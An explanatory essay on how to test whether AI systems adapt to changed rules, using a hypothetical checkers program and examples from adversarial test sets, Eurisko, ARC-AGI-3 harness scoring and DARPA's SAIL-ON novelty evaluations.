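A person who sees a road full of stationary cars knows at once that they are harmless. DQN had learned only from its training games, in which the cars always moved. A variation that is easy for people, who have spent a lifetime among cars, balls and walls, may therefore be hard for a learner without that experience.

Whether this matters depends on what the company claims. The checkers company says its program will play as well as a club player who has had the same practice, so club players are the obvious comparison, whatever they learned in childhood. If a company claimed instead that its program learns quickly from nothing, the organisers could use new copies of the program as the control, training one on ordinary checkers and another on Ruth's game for the same length of time. If both end up equally strong, her game is no harder for that kind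 of learner.

The earlier HackAtari study allows this comparison, and the two yardsticks sometimes disagree. In a boxing game, the change was that the player could punch with only one arm. People went from roughly even to losing by 13 points. Agents that had trained with one arm won by 82, close to the 91 of agents that had trained and played with two. In Kangaroo it was the other way round, with people doing well and the newly trained agents scoring nothing. The Ms. Pac-Man agents did almost equally well whether they had trained and played in the old maze or a new one, which suggests that a new maze is not much harder for them, even though it may have been for people in the later study. (The earlier study's human scores are rough, since some come from only three people.)

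Training a new copy is practical for a small checkers program but far too expensive for a large language model, so people are usually the only comparison available. Jilk accepts that his questions will draw on common background knowledge and makes use of it, since a system with human-level abilities should be able to pick up what most people know. To keep out local trivia, he lets anyone contest a question by trying it on a broader group of people with the same first language.

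Human performance is a poor standard for judging tasks that almost nobody can do. Jilk's rule would exclude every problem in First Proof. The authors' own solutions show that these problems are possible, and the referees' reports show whether the wording is clear, but there is no human average by which to judge their difficulty. Organisers can use such tasks to show that a system succeeds, but they learn much less when it fails.

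### Variations chosen because they defeat one system

Suppose the checkers company has a rival, each firm's program can handle nine in ten of the games that challengers write, and the two programs' failures are unrelated. Joel tries his ideas on the company's program and keeps only the games it loses. On those games the company's program scores zero and the rival's scores about 90%. If he had tried his ideas on the rival's program instead, the scores would be reversed, so neither result shows which program is better.

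In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a milder version of this effect in real tests. They took four sets of language questions, used software to remove the questions that were easy for one chosen model, and tested 18 language models on the rest. In one set, the models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Most models got 80 to 90% of the full set right. After filtering with the strongest model, none got more than 45%, where guessing would give about 33%.

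The ranking of the models depended on which model was used for the filtering. Except for the weakest, models fell several places when the filtering used the same underlying model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had less evidence about questions that people write to fool a model, but it was consistent with this pattern. On questions written to fool RoBERTa-Large, most models scored about as well as guessing, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly worse than guessing.

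The filtering also kept more of the questions on which human judges had disagreed. A challenger who searches for failures can likewise select for flawed tests. Suppose Joel drafts 200 games, of which 10 have faulty rules, and the program fails all 10 of those and 19 of the 190 sound ones. About a third of the 29 failures he can show the audience come from his own mistakes, although faulty games made up only a twentieth of his drafts.

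One defence of such items is that a fault is real however somebody found it. If people can play one of Joel's games and the program can't, the program has a weakness that its owners should know about. Phang and colleagues still think that adversarial tests can be useful. The tests were harder for nearly all the models, and some reshuffling of the models' rankings is natural once every score is close to guessing. They advise testing a wide range of models and not using the targeted model's score to say how hard the test is. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) warns that writers may focus on a few weaknesses and over-represent rare cases, but says that retraining on such items should strengthen a model in the areas they target. It also reports that most Dynabench tasks had no human scores at the time, which makes it hard to tell a model's fault from a bad question.

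The organisers can therefore publish Joel's games as a list of faults in the company's program, with evidence that people could play each one. To compare the program with its rival, they need games written by people who had access to neither program.

### A checkers game that looks fair

Hana's game changes one number in the rules of checkers. She writes, "A man becomes a king when it lands on the sixth row." Anyone who knows checkers seems to understand this at once, and Hana sees no need to test it.

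The organisers ask four club players to try it anyway, on a wooden board. In the second game, a man on the fifth row jumps over a piece on the sixth, which is the king row in this variation, and lands on the seventh. This can't happen in ordinary checkers, where the king row is the last one. Both players treat the man as a king without discussing it and play on.

The referee software, which will run the real test, follows Hana's sentence exactly. The man never landed on the sixth row, so it stays a man. It can step forward to the eighth row, but then it is stuck for the rest of the game because men can't move backwards. The club players and the program would have been playing by different rules. If the program had lost several men in this way, the audience might have concluded that it could not adapt to early kings.

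The players also disagree about what happens when a man jumps, lands on the sixth row, and could then jump a second piece in front of it. Two players say the turn ends, because in ordinary checkers a man that becomes a king stops there. The other two say the man has to keep jumping, because captures are compulsory.

The harness is also faulty, because it works out legal moves from the ordinary rules and so rejects any backward move by a king crowned on the sixth row. The organisers ask the company to make the harness take its list of legal moves from the referee software in every game, which the company can do without learning what Hana has changed.

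Hana's new rule reads: "A man becomes a king when it lands on the sixth or seventh row. Its turn then ends, even if it could capture again." No man can get past both rows without landing on one of them, so the rule covers every case. Four new players then test the rule, because the first four already know what she meant. This time they play through the referee software.

The organisers still need to know whether the game is harder than ordinary checkers. Games between the players can't show this, because each game has one winner and one loser, or a draw, however hard it is. So the players also face a simple program that looks three moves ahead and counts pieces. Two players start with ordinary checkers and two with Hana's game. If they beat the simple program about as often in both, the company can't easily blame a loss on the game's difficulty. The simple program may be weaker at one game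 than the other, but the company's program can play against it too and get the same advantage as the people.

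## Fixing what help the system may use

Now that Hana's game is fair, the organisers have to decide what the program may use to play it. The company may want its engineer on hand in case of trouble, a night of practice on a rented supercomputer, or a new harness for each game. Any of these could turn a loss into a win. The audience would want to know how much of the win was due to the program and how much to the software around it or the people who helped.

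Nobody settled these questions before one of the best-known successes of early AI, and people still disagree about what it showed.

### Eurisko's war game

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a national tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in the Traveller series. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, and the fleets then fight. Lenat had never played the game. He had designed his fleet with a program called Eurisko, and the fleet won all its battles.

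Eurisko invented, tested and revised rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics. Lenat writes in *EURISKO* (1983) that he typed in 146 concepts for the game, such as armour, agility and missiles, and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program changed the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and drafted rules that might explain why one had beaten the other. These rules then guided its next changes. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), the journalist George Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

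Most entrants brought about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire, a typical opponent destroyed about 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost 5 of its own. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one.

Eurisko also exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

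Lenat helped Eurisko throughout. After every 12 hours or so of computing, he went through the results, deleted heuristics that he thought wrong or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. But he credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs.

Some people think Lenat gave the program too much credit. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that the win reflects the game more than it reflects Eurisko. If fleet design decides most battles, any program that simulates enough battles might find a winning fleet. One commenter adds that Lenat was promoting his software, so even the 40% of the credit he gave it is probably too high.

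Lenat's own paper partly supports this view. He calls most of the battles tactically trivial and reports that a similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so Eurisko wasn't the only way to arrive at the idea. However, the game's designers had analysed it by computer and wrongly concluded that about 20 huge ships would be best, so using a computer was evidently not enough. But they had used linear programming, which finds the best mix under a set of simple equations, and their mistake doesn't show that plain simulation would have failed too.

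Two further runs would have helped settle the matter. In one, Eurisko would have worked for the same number of hours without Lenat's reviews. Lenat believed it would have corrected its errors eventually, after wasting a lot of time, and this run would have tested that. In the other, a simple program would have changed fleets at random and kept the winners. If it had also arrived at a fleet like Eurisko's, the heuristics would deserve little of the credit.

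### How far the rules changed in 1982

The 1982 tournament was closer to a variation test, because the organisers changed the rules and Lenat won again with a new fleet from Eurisko. He writes that the changes removed the advantage of most of the first fleet's unusual features. The 1981 fleet included a tiny ship that was almost impossible to hit, which could hold off an enemy while the other ships withdrew for repairs. The new rules banned repairs, so the ship was of little use. Most ships in the second fleet were fast and had no armour. Lenat says that Eurisko's more general heuristics still applied, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs.

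Lenat told Johnson that the organisers did not announce the final set of rules until a week or so before the tournament. His claim is narrower than the popular version of the story, which LessWrong repeats in its article on Eurisko. In that version, the organisers changed the rules a week before the tournament.

A draft of possible changes, Doug Housman's *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, existed five months earlier. The file, dated 4 February 1982, survives in an archived computer directory that bears Lenat's initials. Housman, who ran some of the tournament play, proposed to drop repairs, limit the supply of missiles, give every ship at least a small chance of being hit, and stop players from adding single weapons just to absorb damage. Eurisko's first fleet had benefited, or could have benefited, from every loophole these changes would have closed.

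If Lenat read the draft in February, Eurisko could have practised under the likely rules for months. The file doesn't show whether he read it, or which proposals the organisers adopted. The ban on repairs matches Lenat's account of the final rules. But he also says the changes made large weapons much cheaper, which Housman had not proposed, so the final rules probably contained some surprises.

Later enthusiasts haven't been able to settle it. Pete, who has researched both tournaments on a Traveller forum, finds that accounts disagree about whether the tournaments had special rules, and guesses that the second one probably did. *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, prints the 1981 fleet in detail but not the 1982 fleet, which the hobbyist could not locate. Without the 1982 fleet, nobody can check how much of the design was new.

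Someone also had to enter the new rules into Eurisko. This help is harmless as long as it only states the task, but deleting a bad heuristic supplies part of the answer. The two tournaments are therefore good evidence that Lenat and his program together could adapt to changed rules, and much weaker evidence that the program could have done so by itself.

### What to settle before the test

The checkers organisers can avoid such arguments by writing down in advance what the program may use.

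The organisers start by fixing the version. The company hands over the program and its harness, and the organisers publish a hash of both. After that, the company may not change either, although the program may change itself as it learns. If the program runs on the company's own computers, the organisers can record the version and date, and have it play some ordinary checkers before and after the test. That would reveal a large change in its strength but could easily miss a small one.

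The program has to remember its practice games on Ruth's board to learn from them. The organisers must decide separately whether it may use what it learned there in Piotr's game. If they reset its memory between different games, as ETS did with Companion, the order of the games makes no difference. If they leave the memory alone, they can see whether the program gets better at adapting, but they should give a second copy the same games in a different order.

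A program that can write and run code might build a simulator of Joel's game and practise on it. This shows real ability, provided that the company didn't write the simulator beforehand. Internet access is harder to justify. Give-away checkers is an old game, so a program might find a strategy guide online, which would show only that it can search and read. With internet access, the program might also send out the rules of a variation that the organisers want to reuse.

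The adaptation budget should account for simulated games. The company's claim allows 50 practice games, but a program with a simulator could play a million games against itself between the first and the second, which club players can't do. Before its first tournament, Eurisko had fought only simulated opponents. The organisers don't have to forbid simulated games, but they should cap the computing and report those games separately, since most of the practice would otherwise go uncounted.

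They should also report what the test cost. A program that needs thousands of dollars of computing to learn Hana's game may still have learned it, but readers will want to know the cost.

Repairs by people cause the most trouble once a test has begun. Suppose the harness crashes in Joel's game when the two central squares vanish, because it was written for a board with 32 playable squares. The engineer could fix this in a few minutes. The organisers might allow repairs to the code that passes on positions and moves, but forbid any that affect which move the program chooses. The engineer would work with an organiser watching and would see no other variation. The program would then restart Joel's game with its memory reset. The organisers would publish both versions of the code and report both the crash and the later result.

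A program that needs a larger repair has failed the game under the agreed terms, though the company can still report how many hours the repair took.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation had to make similar decisions for ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games that it launched in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player may have up to five keys and an undo button, and may be able to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

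Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, for instance that objects persist and collide, or that some things pursue goals.

The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the set. They considered two games in the set too alike if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

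This check is lenient. Suppose a program for ordinary checkers takes 400 lines, one for Ruth's cylindrical version takes 410, and one that plays both takes 415. The combined program is longer than 405 lines, half the total of the two separate programs, so ordinary and cylindrical checkers would count as different games. The check can catch near-duplicates, but the designers still have to judge whether two games require different ideas.

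Software also played each game at random to make sure nobody could win by luck. Random play could win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for the tutorials. On the first level of one public game, it wins once in 355 tries.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, with no instructions and about 20 minutes to solve it. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. In all, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidates. By this standard, humans can solve 100% of the games, as the foundation says, but a typical person might not solve them all.

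The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, in two sets of 55. It tests commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending the games to the companies' computers and carries a small risk of leakage. The fully private set is for a Kaggle competition, whose winning programs can run offline. The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

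### Scoring by the number of actions

A system could eventually solve many of these games by trying everything. In a preview contest in 2025, the two best entries did roughly that, and the winner scored 12.58%. The foundation therefore scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with people who were also new to the game.

For each level, the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The foundation divides the baseline by the number of actions the system took and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, it scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

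Suppose that the baseline is 20 actions on every level. A system completes the first two levels in 20 actions each, takes 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its level scores are 100, 100, 25, 25 and 0%. Its score for the game is

(1 × 100 + 2 × 100 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 32%.

The system completed four of the five levels, two of them as efficiently as a person, but scored less than a third. A model can therefore score low on ARC-AGI-3 even if it completes most levels. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, which can offset a slow level but not an unfinished one.

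The foundation also sets an adaptation budget, stopping a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, because a full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A model that finished at the limit would score only 4% for that level, so the foundation considers the effect on scores negligible. But a model has to complete the levels in order, so one that learns slowly at first and then quickly could be stopped on the second level and never reach the later ones, which count for most of the score.

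Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model may reason for as long as it likes before each move, and any code it runs in private does not count. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs. The foundation reports the cost in dollars separately.

The scoring rule changed soon after the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original baseline was the second-best of the ten people, with no bonus for beating it. By the 20 April version of *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation had moved to the easier baseline and added the bonus. Every leading model scored under 1% by either rule, so the change made little difference at the time, but it would have been harder to defend after a closer result.

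### How much the harness adds

At the launch, the foundation's policy was to test models with almost no harness. The foundation used a short prompt to tell the model that it was playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to send a move. It carried the model's reply over to the next turn and gave the model no tools.

The foundation wanted to exclude two kinds of preparation. The first is preparation for particular games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying the moves of people who had solved them. The second is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, either by training a model on similar tasks, as may have happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, or by writing advice about such games into a harness. The foundation puts scores from harnesses of this kind on a separate community leaderboard, which it doesn't normally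 verify.

The policy drew on an experiment in which the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested these harnesses on all the public games, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University had noticed that the large grids soon reach the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Its harness stored the whole history of a game and let the model search it by writing code. On a version of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with this one. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

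Opus 4.6 nearly matched people on TR87 once it had a different harness (the software around the model), which shows that it could make sense of the grids and send valid moves. A score can badly mislead readers if it is reported without the harness.

The foundation also concludes that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder accordingly describes TR87 as a known game and BP35 as an unfamiliar one. But the foundation names three games as the harness's targets, and TR87 is not among them, so both games seem to have been new to the builders. If so, the harness succeeded on one unseen game and failed on another. That is still a reason not to trust a score from a few games, but it is weaker evidence against harnesses in general.

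### From under 1% to 100%

Scores stayed low through the spring. The foundation analysed 160 recorded runs and found that models often mistook a new game for a familiar one such as Tetris or Breakout, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about 20 times the score of GPT-5.5 three months earlier.

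Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 soon reached 30.2%, and OpenAI objected to the comparison. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings from its own commercial service. One kept the reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Its score rose to 38.3%.

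By September the foundation was publishing two scores for some models. In its Standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize on 3 September, gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

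Those two figures come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, so a fairer comparison holds that constant.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |

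More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A likely explanation is that the Standard harness discards the model's reasoning after every move, so the model has to work much of it out again, which it can do only if it reasons at length each time.

More reasoning also made the tests cheaper, because Astra then needed fewer moves. The run that scored 62.7% still cost about $475 for each of the 55 games. The foundation had paid its human players a fee that came to roughly $15 a game, plus $5 for each game they solved. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget for the Kaggle contests of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task.

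In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported. It used a provider adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the model's score on the Standard harness and the other results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
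|---|---|---|---|
| March–April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November–December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The figures in the Standard column aren't fully comparable, because the foundation described its official set-up differently in April and in September. But a change in the notes a model may keep could hardly account for most of a rise from under 1% to 81%.

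Tufa Labs won the separate Kaggle competition with a score of 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, the team had already won a mid-year prize with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Its members knew what kind of game to expect and built their program for it, like the entrants in Pell's Metagame. Their score shows that people can prepare a small system to learn unseen games of a known kind, but not how that system would cope with anything else.

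### A common harness or the provider's own

A common harness makes scores easier to compare. If every model gets the same prompt and the same way of keeping notes, a difference in scores must come from the models or from how well each one suits the harness. The choice of setup can reverse a ranking. Opus 5 was well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the official harness but behind it with OpenAI's settings.

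But the same harness may not suit every model equally well. The argument in July was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older kind of connection, without features that Anthropic's connection already offered. Someone who wants to know what a model can do for a customer also has little reason to switch off a setting that any customer can use, because they would see the setting as part of the product.

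The boundary between model and harness also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outside researchers first added it to GPT-3 as a kind of harness, and OpenAI later built it into its model o1. A rule that bans everything outside the model would have excluded the technique at first and allowed it later, although it served the same purpose both times.

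Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, told OpenAI that he rejects harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to all users of the service. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", which he can accept if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

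This rule is sensible, though outsiders can check only part of it. They can see whether a setting is available to everyone, but they can't easily tell why a company developed it, and a company could improve a general setting by trying it on the public games. Organisers can make the rule stricter by accepting only settings that were on sale before they announced the test. They can also try the setting on unrelated tasks, where a general-purpose one should help too.

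It makes sense to run both versions when the budget allows, as the foundation now does. Readers can use the common harness to compare models and the provider's settings to see what the product can do. Running both also shows how far the scores differ. For GPT-6.2 Astra the gap is about 30 points, which means that much of what the model lacked on the Standard harness was a good way to keep its earlier work.

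The choice is easier for the checkers company because its claim is about the program as the company supplies it. The organisers should test the program and its harness together, using the version the company sealed before Ruth and the others began to write. They can then use the table below to decide on any further help.

| What the organisers allow | What a good result lets them conclude |
|---|---|
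| The sealed program and harness, with no help from staff | The company's system coped with the variation by itself. |
| One common harness for several systems | One system did better than another in that set-up. Each might do better still in its own. |
| A provider's general settings, open to all users | A customer could get this result from the product. Comparisons between companies are less exact. |
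| A harness made for this kind of test | The developers and the model together can handle tasks of this kind. The result says little about other tasks. |
| Memory carried from one variation to the next | The system coped with the help of earlier variations, so the order may have mattered. |
| Tools for writing and running code | The system can build aids for itself, if the developer did not supply them ready-made. |
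| Internet access | The system found a solution or worked one out, and only the records can show which. |
| Unlimited simulated practice | The system can master the task with enough computing. It may not learn quickly. |
| Recorded repairs to how positions and moves are passed on | Much the same as with no repairs, provided that the system starts the variation again. |
| A person who corrects the system's strategy | The person and the system can do it together, as Lenat and Eurisko did. |

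## Measuring whether the system learned

Suppose the program plays 50 games on Ruth's cylinder and wins 25. It may have learned nothing and won about half its games throughout, or it may have improved, losing nearly every early game and winning nearly every late one. The organisers therefore need the result of every game, in order.

### Three numbers from a learning curve

A learning curve plots a system's score against the amount of practice it has had. The organisers should use it to measure the system's score on its first attempt, its score after practice, and how fast it improved in between.

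The score on first contact shows how far the system's existing skill carries over to the new task. Even a high score isn't evidence of learning from practice, because the system hasn't practiced yet. The score after practice shows what the system can reach within its adaptation budget. Adaptation speed distinguishes a program that adapts in five games from one that needs fifty, and ARC-AGI-3's efficiency score makes a similar distinction by number of actions.

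Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, measured all three in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained a neural network on this task for 500,000 steps, then changed which of two keys opened the door. Before it could adapt, the agent earned a reward of about 0.05, against zero for random moves. After one further attempt it earned 0.22, and it took another 300,000 steps to settle at about 0.8. Judged by its final score alone, the agent coped fairly well, but it adapted more slowly than most people, who would try the other key within a minute.

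A program's initial skill at a new game is hard to measure, because it can play the game for the first time only once and the result is only a win or a loss. The organisers can start 40 identical copies of the sealed program, have each play 50 games from varied openings, and plot the share of copies that won game 1, game 2 and so on. They can't reset people, so plotting the same curve for humans requires a group of players who are new to the game.

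The opponent's skill also has to stay the same. If club players are learning Ruth's game too, the program might improve with every game and still win no more often. The simple program that looks three moves ahead, which the organisers used in the fairness check, is a better opponent for measuring the learning curve. The club players can play in the final match, since the company's claim is about them.

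To measure how quickly a system learns, the organisers can average its score over the whole practice period. Suppose two programs each win 20% of their games at first and 60% once they improve. One improves after 10 games and the other after 40. Over 50 games, the quick learner wins 52% and the slow one 28%. This average depends on how long the practice lasts, so the organisers must fix the length beforehand. *NovelGym* (2024), a later test platform, ends practice either at a set time or when the system meets a criterion for having settled down. A set time suits the checkers company, which claimed that 50 games would be enough.

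When a change makes a task easier, a flat performance curve can hide a failure to learn. In one of Balloch's examples, a locked door becomes unlocked, and an agent that doesn't explore may keep fetching a key it no longer needs. A program could likewise win Piotr's game as often as before without discovering that it is allowed to decline a capture, so someone should check whether it ever declines one.

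### What to compare the curve with

A rising curve doesn't prove that the program learned. The later openings may have been easier, for instance. Three controls help rule out other explanations.

The most important comparison is with a copy of the system that has its learning switched off and plays the same openings against the same opponent. If the copy's results also rise, practice isn't the cause. A language model's network normally stays fixed while people use it, so the organisers can switch off the copy's learning by clearing its notes and history after every game.

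Comparing the system with an untrained copy shows how much the earlier training helped. The copy receives Ruth's rules and the same 50 games but has never played checkers. This comparison matters because programs that learn by trial and error often take as long to adapt to a change as to train from scratch, as Thai, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments*.

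Finally, the program should play ordinary checkers again, because neural networks can abruptly lose an old skill while learning a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Balloch and colleagues note that tests of adaptation usually score an agent only on its current world, so they would miss such a loss.

Here are some invented results against the simple program, averaged over many copies.

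| Player | Ruth's board, games 1–5 | Ruth's board, games 46–50 | Ordinary checkers, before | Ordinary checkers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 30% | 60% | 75% | 74% |
| Copy with learning off | 30% | 31% | 75% | 75% |
| Untrained copy | 3% | 25% | 3% | 9% |

The program gained 30 points on Ruth's board while the frozen copy gained one, so practice caused the improvement. The untrained copy also improved but reached only 25%, so the program's earlier training helped a lot. The program also kept its skill at ordinary checkers. If its score there had dropped to 40%, it would have learned the new game but lost skill at the old one, which would matter to the company's customers.

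### How SAIL-ON hid its changes

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, made the test harder by not telling the agents when the task would change. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include organisers and participants, says that earlier researchers had often designed both the agent and its test. DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, separated by what it called a firewall. It also made each agent work in several domains so that a team couldn't tailor its agent to one game.

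The evaluators' surprises varied. Washington State Magazine describes some used by Washington State University's team. The team added wind or a slope to a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. In a version of the shooting game Doom, they suddenly moved enemies to other rooms or took away the spare ammunition.

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes the protocol. An agent first trains on the ordinary task. The test, called a trial, begins with more ordinary tasks. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduce a change that lasts until the end of the trial. The agent attempts each task once, in order. After each task, the evaluators record the agent's score and its estimate of the probability that something has changed. An estimate above a threshold counts as signaling a change. The agent may learn throughout the trial, but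 the evaluators reset it before the next one.

Kejriwal and Thomas describe how this worked in Monopoly. In a run of 40 games, games 1 to 9 might follow the usual rules and games 10 to 40 the altered ones. The agent played against three programs with fixed strategies. Some changes varied from game to game, so one game might have three dice and the next five. The evaluators had a library of about 45 to 50 changes and repeated the run several times for each. Before the formal test, they checked that the agents didn't crash. They also relied on the builders' good faith, because an agent could in principle spot a change from a quirk in the software's messages instead of from the game.

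An agent can notice many changes by comparing what it expects with what it sees. The agent that Thai and colleagues built for Monopoly predicts the state of the board and looks for mismatches, such as an opponent making a move that the agent's rules forbid. A loaded die is harder to notice because it can be detected only over a long series of rolls.

The evaluators credited an agent with detecting a change only if it signaled after the change and had raised no false alarm beforehand. Pinto and colleagues explain why ordinary accuracy would be an unsuitable measure. Suppose a trial has 4 ordinary games followed by 36 altered ones, and an agent reports a change in every game. It is right 90% of the time without having detected anything. Under SAIL-ON's rule it scores zero, because its first four reports are false alarms. When an agent detected the change correctly, the evaluators also counted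 how many altered games passed before it signaled.

In SAIL-ON's military scenario, an agent earned credit for noticing a problem even if it did not solve it. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* gives an agent 1 point for completing the mission and half a point for recognising the change well enough to call the mission off.

To measure adaptation, the evaluators compared the agent with a baseline agent, a good conventional program that wasn't built to handle surprises. They used two ratios:

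reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

task improvement = agent's score after the change ÷ (agent's score after + baseline's score after)

Suppose the baseline agent wins 50% of its games before the change and 20% after it, while the new agent wins 40% after it. Reaction performance is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. Task improvement is 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or about 0.67. A score of 0.5 would mean the two agents did equally well after the change. The evaluators calculated task improvement for all the altered games and separately for the first and last tenth of them, which gives a rough learning curve.

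Neither ratio includes the agent's score before the change, so an agent that fell from 80% to 40% gets the same marks as one that won 40% throughout. A strong player can therefore look adaptable even after a large drop, because it started with a higher score.

### What happened in Monopoly

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* how their Monopoly agent did against other teams' agents in one of these evaluations. The agent considers one move at a time and rates the resulting position with a formula that uses the current rents, board layout and dice odds. When it detects a change in any of these, it updates the formula.

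Each trial had 100 games against three of the evaluators' programs. Before SAIL-ON settled on its eight levels, the evaluators sorted their changes into three types. Class changes add new kinds of object or action, attribute changes alter values such as rents and mortgage rates, and representation changes move properties or put them in different colour sets.

| Change | Correctly detected, agent | Correctly detected, best competitor | Games won, agent | Games won, best competitor |
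|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 64.9% | 61.9% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70.5% | 62.3% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78.1% | 50.9% |
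| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

The agent won more games than its best competitor after eight of the nine kinds of change. It won fewer after hard class changes, where its win rate fell by almost 48 points from its usual level. It detected those changes twice as often as its best competitor, so failure to notice them doesn't explain the result. Its formula may have had a place for a new rent but not for a completely new kind of object. The evaluators kept the changes secret, so the agent's builders could not say what had caused the drop.

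Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent was 13 points ahead in the ordinary game and still 13 points ahead after easy class changes. They take its wins as a sign that it adjusts well to changes, but the table supports that less strongly than it seems to, because a better Monopoly player could get the same result without adapting at all.

After hard representation changes, the agent won more often than in the ordinary game, although it detected only 32% of them. Its three opponents couldn't adapt, so the new layout may simply have hurt their play more. The paper doesn't report results for a copy of the agent with updating switched off, which would have shown how much the updating contributed. It also gives no margins of error or number of trials, so some smaller differences, such as the 3 points on medium class changes, could be due to chance.

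### A later test with frozen copies

Gamage and colleagues ran the missing control in Angry Birds, another of SAIL-ON's domains. They tested three versions of DQN, the kind of neural network that had learned Atari games. One had its learning switched off, one kept training in the usual way, and one used NAPPING, a component designed for adapting to changes. After each change, every version attempted 40 altered tasks. The table gives the share of the last 20 that each version passed.

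| Change | Learning off | Usual training | With NAPPING |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pig or block has a new colour | 65% | 66% | 79% |
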